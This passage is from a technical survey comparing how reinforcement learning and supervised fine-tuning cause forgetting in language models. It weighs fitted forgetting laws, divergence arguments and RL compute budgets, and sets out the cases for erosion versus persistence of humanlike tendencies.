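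Long training can also push the model past the nearest solution. The theorem assumes that the model fits each round's target almost exactly, but ordinary training takes small gradient steps. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, note that in their simplified model, training without a KL penalty collapses onto the correct strategies that were most probable at the start. More probable answers are sampled more often, so they are reinforced more. In the example above, frustration would disappear even though it does no harm. The divergence (trained‖original) would rise only from 0.69 to 0.92 nats, so a tendency can disappear completely with only a small change in divergence.

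The theorem and the forgetting law also use opposite directions of divergence. The theorem minimizes trained‖original, while the law uses original‖trained, which grows without limit as a model stops making mistakes it used to make. If a model starts with a 50% error rate and the relative probabilities of its correct answers stay the same, the law's divergence is 1.6 nats when the error rate reaches 1% and 2.8 nats at 0.1%. In a long training run, the law could therefore predict more forgetting when the model has only become more reliable.

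Finally, the theorem assumes a family of policies with a single nearest solution, a condition that Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge neural networks don't generally meet. Several correct policies might be equally near, and chance could decide which one a run reaches. Two networks can also give identical answers to the training prompts but very different answers to other prompts, where forgetting happens and which the theorem doesn't cover. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism linking divergence on the new task to damage elsewhere, and that the law is untested at the scale of the largest models.

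### Retaining by Doing: two directions of divergence

A month later, *Retaining by Doing* compared the same two methods and reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data. It covered Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on instruction following (IFEval), academic questions (MMLU) or an arithmetic game (Countdown). These are the results for the larger models, in percentage points, with the gain on the trained task followed by the average drop on the others:

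| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

A negative drop is an improvement. The researchers also had the models answer general chat requests and counted how often a judge preferred their answers to GPT-4's. Llama's win rate was 41.6% before training and between 41.2% and 43.1% after reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning it was 23.5% for instruction following, 11.6% for academic questions and 0% for the arithmetic game. This chat test comes closer to measuring general manner than most of the benchmarks do, though the amounts of training were small.

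*Retaining by Doing* explains the difference by the direction of divergence from an ideal policy, one that has the new skill and keeps the old ones. Fine-tuning minimizes the divergence ideal‖model, which heavily penalizes the model for missing anything the ideal policy does. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes model‖ideal, which penalizes the model for doing things the ideal policy wouldn't. This explanation is counterintuitive, because fine-tuning tries to cover everything the ideal policy does and so might be expected to retain more.

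Simulations with bell curves show when that expectation holds. If the model is a single bell curve that must move from the old behavior to the new, reinforcement learning forgets slightly more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old behavior compared with 0.64 for fine-tuning. If the model already has two curves, reinforcement learning can move one to the new behavior and leave the other almost unchanged, while fine-tuning loses 0.12 of the overlap. But when the new behavior is far from both starting curves, reinforcement learning begins to forget too.

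The language-model results are harder to reconcile with the oracle experiment. One fine-tuning method used only the original model's right answers, which are samples from the nearest correct distribution, so it should have caused little forgetting. Yet the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training this way on MMLU. With five samples per prompt and repeated passes, the model may have memorized particular answers instead of matching the distribution. Its divergence was indeed nearly ten times that of the GRPO model. Generating fresh answers at the start of every pass removed most of the forgetting.

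Divergence was also a weaker predictor here. Its correlation with forgetting across models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning on the model's own MMLU answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while GRPO on Countdown gave a divergence of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9. The researchers estimated divergence from only 100 examples, but a difference this large suggests that a law fitted to one task can't be applied to another.

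### Two ways to forget

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) formalizes the picture of two bell curves in theorems. Its model produces the old behavior with probability β and the new one with probability 1 − β. The paper distinguishes mass forgetting, in which β falls to zero, from component drift, in which the old behavior keeps a share of the output but changes in content.

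When the two behaviors don't overlap and the model already represents both perfectly, the loss for fine-tuning on new data alone is

−ln(1 − β)

This is 1.39 at β = 0.75 and 0 at β = 0, so training removes the old behavior completely. For reinforcement learning toward a target that keeps a share α of the old behavior, the loss is

β × ln(β/α) + (1 − β) × ln((1 − β)/(1 − α))

With α = 0.75, this is 0 at β = 0.75 and 1.39 at β = 0, so training preserves the old behavior. Drift depends on overlap. For two equally wide bell curves with centers δ standard deviations apart, the overlap is exp(−δ²/8), which is 0.61 at δ = 2, 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.01 at δ = 6. Learning a behavior very different from the old one therefore barely changes the old one's content.

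In this theory, the old behavior is protected because the target is assumed to include it. A KL penalty toward the starting model provides a similar target, but the language models in *RL's Razor* were trained without that penalty. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also analyze TTT-Discover, a recent method related to reinforcement learning, and find that it can still lose the old behavior if its pull toward the starting model is too weak.

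The theory doesn't include prompts, so old and new behaviors compete for the same probability. It predicts that if replayed data makes up 5% of the training data, the old behavior will keep a 5% share of the probability. But in the runs of Ibrahim and colleagues, 5% replay kept 88% of the larger model's advantage on old text. A real model can keep both behaviors because it can tell from the context which kind of text to continue.

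### Tests from 2026

Some later experiments support the main finding. In *GFT* (2026), a model trained with GRPO largely kept its earlier abilities and diverged little from the original, while the fine-tuned model diverged the most and forgot the most. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in robot models that learned several tasks in turn by reinforcement learning, but removing any one part of the training recipe caused severe forgetting.

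An experiment in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the divergence law. It used the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and science questions as Shenfeld and colleagues, but the model trained with reinforcement learning retained more than the fine-tuned one despite diverging further from the original. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model relied on for the task, compared with 52% after fine-tuning. The experiment isn't a clean replication, because reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model and the researchers measured divergence on the old tasks.

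Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on five tasks in a row. Standard reinforcement learning forgot the earlier tasks severely. A KL penalty on the current task failed to prevent this and slowed learning. Luo and colleagues prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

range of possible rewards × √(response length / 2 × average divergence per token on the old task)

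With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token limits the loss in reward to 0.22. At 0.002 nats per token, the limit is 1, which is already the largest possible loss. These limits depend on the divergence on old prompts. Divergence on new prompts can substitute for it only when the old and new tasks are similar, which may be why Shenfeld and colleagues' law worked better in their experiments than in others.

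Cheng and colleagues did more training than most of these studies. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on math for 200 steps, with 16 responses to each of 512 prompts per step, or about 1.6 million responses per run. Both models improved at math, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse, although the training data were the same. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't reliably preserve other abilities, even when it improves the trained task.

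The Qwen model also used fewer solution methods per question (2.66 instead of 3.24), which fits the prediction that training concentrates a model on likely strategies. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition, its single-attempt accuracy rose, but it solved fewer of the problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. On a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, however, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%.

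In Cheng and colleagues' theory, if a new prompt resembles the training prompts but needs a strategy they don't reward, training suppresses that strategy. When the researchers extended the Qwen runs to 350 steps, curves fitted to the first 200 steps predicted math scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. Side effects are therefore harder to forecast from a short run than progress on the trained task.

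Longer training can also undo what reinforcement learning taught. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 160 programming tasks, with five updates per pass. One standard recipe reached a success rate of about 70%, then collapsed by the eleventh pass. A version with stricter rewards held 74.5% until about pass 42. After further fixes, including checks on the format of the raw output, the model averaged 95.8% over passes 200 to 230, around 1,000 updates into training. The collapses therefore came from faults in the recipe, not just from the length of the run.

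Their system generated responses while the model was being updated, so the training responses came from versions that were on average two to three updates old. *Retaining by Doing* suggests that slightly outdated responses still protect older abilities, but it tested this on much shorter runs. Liu and colleagues tracked tasks the model learned during reinforcement learning, so the collapses they observed don't show whether it also lost pretrained abilities.

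## Applying the fitted laws to reinforcement-learning budgets

Cheng and colleagues trained on about 1.6 million responses per run, far less reinforcement learning than some companies now do. Companies seldom publish what their models forgot during training. Estimates from the forgetting laws contradict each other at those companies' budgets and are sometimes impossible.

### How large the budgets are

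In July 2025 xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4's reasoning with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The phrase could mean that pretraining and reinforcement learning used equal compute, or only a similar number of chips. xAI also said the run took more than ten times as much compute as it had used before. *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo's article in The Information, gives the comparison as ten times the reinforcement-learning compute of Grok 3.

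*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, is clearer. It reports that this version received 20 times more reinforcement learning than the previous one, on the same pretrained model. It also reports that all training after pretraining used more compute than pretraining itself, so the ratio of later compute to pretraining compute exceeds 1. If nearly all of that later compute was reinforcement learning, the previous version's ratio was 0.05 or a little more.

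Outside estimates are less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI started from what is known about Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI scaled up, so the estimate can't confirm how xAI divided the total between the two stages.

Even an exact compute ratio would overstate how many tokens change the model. By the usual approximation, a model with N parameters needs 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on one. A pretraining token therefore takes 6N operations, but a reinforcement-learning token takes at least 8N because the model has to generate it first. Equal compute allows at most three quarters as many training tokens in reinforcement learning, and only 43% as many if the developer discards three of every four responses. Chips also run less efficiently in reinforcement learning.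 Epoch AI assumes that they reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed there and 15% to 35% in pretraining. With equal chip hours and no discarded responses, the ratio of reinforcement-learning to pretraining tokens would then be between about 0.1 and 1. Developers can also exclude some tokens in each sequence from the loss, such as replies from a tool or an opponent, so these don't count as training tokens.

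### How much a reward can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a stronger argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most 1 bit for a whole response, which might be 10,000 tokens long if it contains a long chain of reasoning. When an agent writes a million tokens for a task, the information per token is about a million times lower than in pretraining.

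The maximum of 1 bit applies only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate the reward carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08.

Ord estimates that GPT-4 had about 10 trillion pretraining tokens, or 30 trillion bits at 3 bits each. Suppose a company gave such a model the same number of reinforcement-learning tokens in responses of 10,000 tokens:

10 trillion / 10,000 = 1 billion responses, or at most 1 billion bits

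That is 125 megabytes, compared with 3.75 terabytes from pretraining. The ratio is 1 in tokens and 1/30,000 in information.

Ord cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit could raise them, and that some bits are worth much more than others. He suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the trained areas but little breadth. In reply to his wider argument, Epoch AI said that public data on how reinforcement learning scales are scarce and that its efficiency has probably improved a lot since OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

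A model can lose pretrained knowledge without receiving any new information, as Springer and colleagues showed by damaging models with random noise. Even when the reward is a single bit, every token in the response contributes to the update, and Adam rescales small gradients into steps of roughly normal size. The low information content of the reward limits what reinforcement learning can put in place of pretrained behavior, but not how much of that behavior it can damage.

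### Solving the Apple law for a one-nat rise

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* gives the rise in pretraining loss from the model's size and the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens. Without replay, we can solve its formula for the tokens:

D = [ (rise − E) × N^α / A ]^(1/β)

For the largest model, with 1.27 billion parameters, a rise of one nat would take

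arXiv: (0.94 × 5.46 million / 1,523)^(1/0.30) ≈ 570 billion tokens

DM Mathematics: (0.94 × 5.46 million / 389)^(1/0.44) ≈ 2.3 billion tokens

That model had 100 billion tokens of pretraining, so the ratios are 5.7 and 0.023, a spread of about 250 times between two kinds of text. (Leaving out the constant E gives 700 billion and 2.7 billion.) The same calculation for four domains and two model sizes gives these amounts:

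| Domain | Tokens, 41 million parameters | Training ratio | Tokens, 1.27 billion parameters | Training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM Mathematics | 7 million | 0.0014 | 2.3 billion | 0.023 |
| GitHub | 140 million | 0.028 | 82 billion | 0.82 |
| arXiv | 120 million | 0.024 | 570 billion | 5.7 |
| Wikipedia | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 4 million | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10¹³ |

Only the entry for the small model on DM Mathematics lies within the range that Bethune and colleagues tested, which ended at 30 million tokens. The figure for the large model on arXiv is 19,000 times that limit. The Wikipedia figures far exceed the amount of text that exists, because with an exponent of 0.10, doubling the forgetting takes about a thousand times as much data. Small errors in the exponents also change the estimates a lot. The paper gives β for arXiv as 0.30, and with the other constants fixed, values that round to 0.30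 give estimates between 370 and 900 billion tokens.

Ibrahim and colleagues' long runs allow a rough check of the law. They trained a model with 405 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of German after its English pretraining. The closest domain in the Apple study is EuroParl, proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. Its constants predict a rise of 6.8 nats, but the measured rise was 1.39. For the same model trained on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, the constants for OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, predict a rise of 0.27 nats, which matches the measurement. For the model with 10 billion parameters, they predict 0.13, and the measured rise was 0.23. The exact match is probably luck, since the two groups used different corpora and learning rates. The German result suggests that the law greatly overestimates forgetting when the new text is very different and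 the run is long.

### Two laws, two shapes

The Apple formula has no upper limit, because its middle term grows as a power of the number of tokens. Kalajdzievski's formula for LoRA fine-tuning behaves in the opposite way. As the number of steps grows, forgetting approaches a ceiling of 0.99 nats for OpenOrca and 1.08 for News. Both laws can be extended beyond the longest training in their own experiments, which was 30 million tokens for the Apple law and 260 steps for LoRA:

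| Amount of training | Apple law, arXiv | Apple law, DM Mathematics | LoRA law, OpenOrca, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tested | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 10 times as much | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 100 times | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 times | 0.45 | 2.96 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 times | 0.83 | 8.06 | 0.98 |
| No limit | grows without end | grows without end | 0.99 |

The Apple columns are for the 1.27-billion-parameter model. All values are in nats, but the two laws measure forgetting differently, so only their growth can be compared.

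Both shapes fail when extrapolated far enough. Under the formula, the Apple model's loss would rise from roughly 2.5 nats to about 10.6 after 300 billion tokens of DM Mathematics. A model that gave equal probability to every token in its vocabulary would do slightly better, at 10.4. Forgetting must therefore level off somewhere, which the formula does not account for.

The LoRA ceiling means that the average probability the fine-tuned model gives to the token the original model rated most likely would never fall below about 0.37 (a geometric mean), however long it trained. In Kalajdzievski's formula, forgetting is a linear function of the fine-tuning loss, and that loss has a floor that more training can't lower (0.61 nats for OpenOrca), so forgetting stops when the loss stops falling. Kalajdzievski fitted the curve only to training before any overfitting, so the data can't confirm the ceiling.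 Luo, Lee and colleagues found that noise can keep eroding representations after a behavior has settled, which is evidence against the ceiling.

Reinforcement learning also has a kind of floor, because GRPO makes no update from a prompt when every response to it is right. But developers can supply harder tasks when the old ones become easy, so a long run need not reach that floor.

### What separates the laws from reinforcement learning

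Neither group trained a model with reinforcement learning, and the differences don't all push the prediction the same way.

| | Experiments behind the laws | Large reinforcement-learning run | Probable effect on forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Fixed text by other writers | Responses the model has just written | Less than predicted |
| Objective | Predict every token | Earn a reward for the whole response | Less for habits the reward ignores, more for habits it penalizes |
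| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ for the largest Apple model | 5 × 10⁻⁷ in OLMo 2, up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ elsewhere | Either way |
| Diversity of tasks | One domain per run | Math, code and, at xAI, many other subjects | Probably less |
| Replay | 0% to 5% in the Apple runs, none in the LoRA runs | Often a KL penalty instead of old text | Depends on its strength |
| Measure | Loss on web text, or agreement with old predictions | What the model does | Loss of a rare tendency may go unnoticed |

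The data source also makes it unclear which number to use in the formulas. The Apple law uses the number of distinct tokens, which in reinforcement learning could mean the tokens in the prompts or in the responses. OLMo 2's run used at most 125,000 prompts, or about 12 million tokens assuming 100 tokens per prompt, and about 2 billion response tokens. Using the response tokens instead of the prompt tokens makes the law's middle term about five times larger with the arXiv exponent and nine times larger with the DM Mathematics exponent.

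The KL law of Shenfeld and colleagues does come from reinforcement learning, but its input is the trained model's divergence. Nobody can calculate that from a compute budget, so the law can't predict forgetting in advance.

### A study that varies both stages

Shen and colleagues did vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together. They pretrained chess models on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games and fine-tuned them on generated chains of possible moves. They then trained models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, on chess puzzles with GRPO for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. Their law for the share of puzzles solved is

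score = f(pretraining loss) + g(size, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

The function f gives the score at a reference amount of reinforcement learning, and it is higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, and it grows with the amount of pretraining. Longer pretraining therefore made the models better at the start and made them improve faster.

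The law also gives the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For models with 50 to 680 million parameters, reinforcement learning should get about 20% to 28% of the compute, and the share rises with the budget. This is 0.25 to 0.39 times the pretraining compute, well below the ratio Cursor reports. But the calculation only covers budgets up to 10²¹ operations, perhaps a hundred thousand times less than Epoch's estimate implies for Grok 4.

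The study doesn't directly measure the loss of an earlier ability. Shen and colleagues measured how well the models predicted human games after pretraining, but their main results don't show whether the models still predicted those games after reinforcement learning. That comparison would have measured forgetting, because the chess models learned to play like humans in pretraining. Shen and colleagues have released models and datasets, so another group could probably run this test.

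Their analysis of individual moves shows that, on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move the model had favored. They also tested whether training had simply exaggerated every preference by the same factor, and this explanation fit only moderately well. So even short runs can bring out behavior that the model rarely showed before.

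### The case for erosion

One argument that large reinforcement-learning budgets will wear away humanlike tendencies starts from how fast those budgets grow. In Shen and colleagues' law, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain in skill, so steady progress requires much larger runs each time. The number of updates that could damage older behavior grows with the budget, and so rises much faster than skill does.

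Small disadvantages can also compound. If a model expresses frustration in 20% of its replies, and those replies succeed 49% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time, keeping only the successful replies multiplies the odds of frustration by 0.98. If a run repeats this on a series of new tasks and the change carries over, frustration falls to about 3% of replies after 100 rounds and 0.4% after 200. A long run could therefore almost eliminate the tendency because of a one-point difference in success that a benchmark would hardly detect.

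A tendency could also fade without lowering reward. Training on the model's own samples can drift toward whatever was already common, as in Cheng and colleagues' simplified model, and noise can erode representations that training doesn't maintain. In fine-tuning experiments, the bilingual model stopped writing French at a ratio below 0.001, and assistants lost many of their refusals after a few million tokens of harmless text. If so little training can change behavior, reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining is large enough to change it too.

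This argument is weakest where it moves from "can" to "must". The frustration example assumes a small penalty in every round, but a tendency might instead help the model or make no difference. The French and the refusals disappeared under training on fixed text that contained neither, whereas in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own responses, which still contain its habits.

### The case for persistence

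The best argument against applying the fitted laws to reinforcement learning is that it trains the model on its own responses. In Shenfeld and colleagues' idealized account, this leaves habits that don't affect success as common as they were. Comparisons of methods support this account. The Llama model in *Retaining by Doing* won about as many general chat comparisons after reinforcement learning as before, while supervised fine-tuning cut its win rate sharply.

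Pretraining gives a model information from an enormous amount of human text. If Ord is right, a reinforcement-learning run with as many tokens could give it only a small fraction as much. Such a run could teach the model when to use an ability or a manner, but it could hardly build a whole new character from rewards alone. Later training on text carries far more information per token, yet even that left many abilities in place. Code Llama kept most of its general math score at a ratio of 0.25, and the values that Tice and colleagues taught during pretraining mostly survived a ratio of up to 0.009.

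Developers also have reason to preserve an assistant's general manner. They can add replay, a KL penalty or training on conversations, and check the result before release.

The evidence for persistence, though, comes from controlled reinforcement-learning runs of at most a few billion tokens, against trillions in pretraining, so it reveals little about what happens when the two amounts are close to equal. Released models come from much larger runs, but their developers chose the data, the penalties and the final touch-up training. A released model that still sounds human may have kept its character through reinforcement learning, or its developer may have trained it back in.

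The two sides differ mainly over what happens to a tendency that the reward neither favors nor punishes. Under the erosion view, it should become rarer as the number of updates grows, whereas under the persistence view its rate should stay about level and only tendencies that affect the reward should change. Measuring the same tendency at several points in one long run, with no training on conversations in between, would distinguish these predictions.
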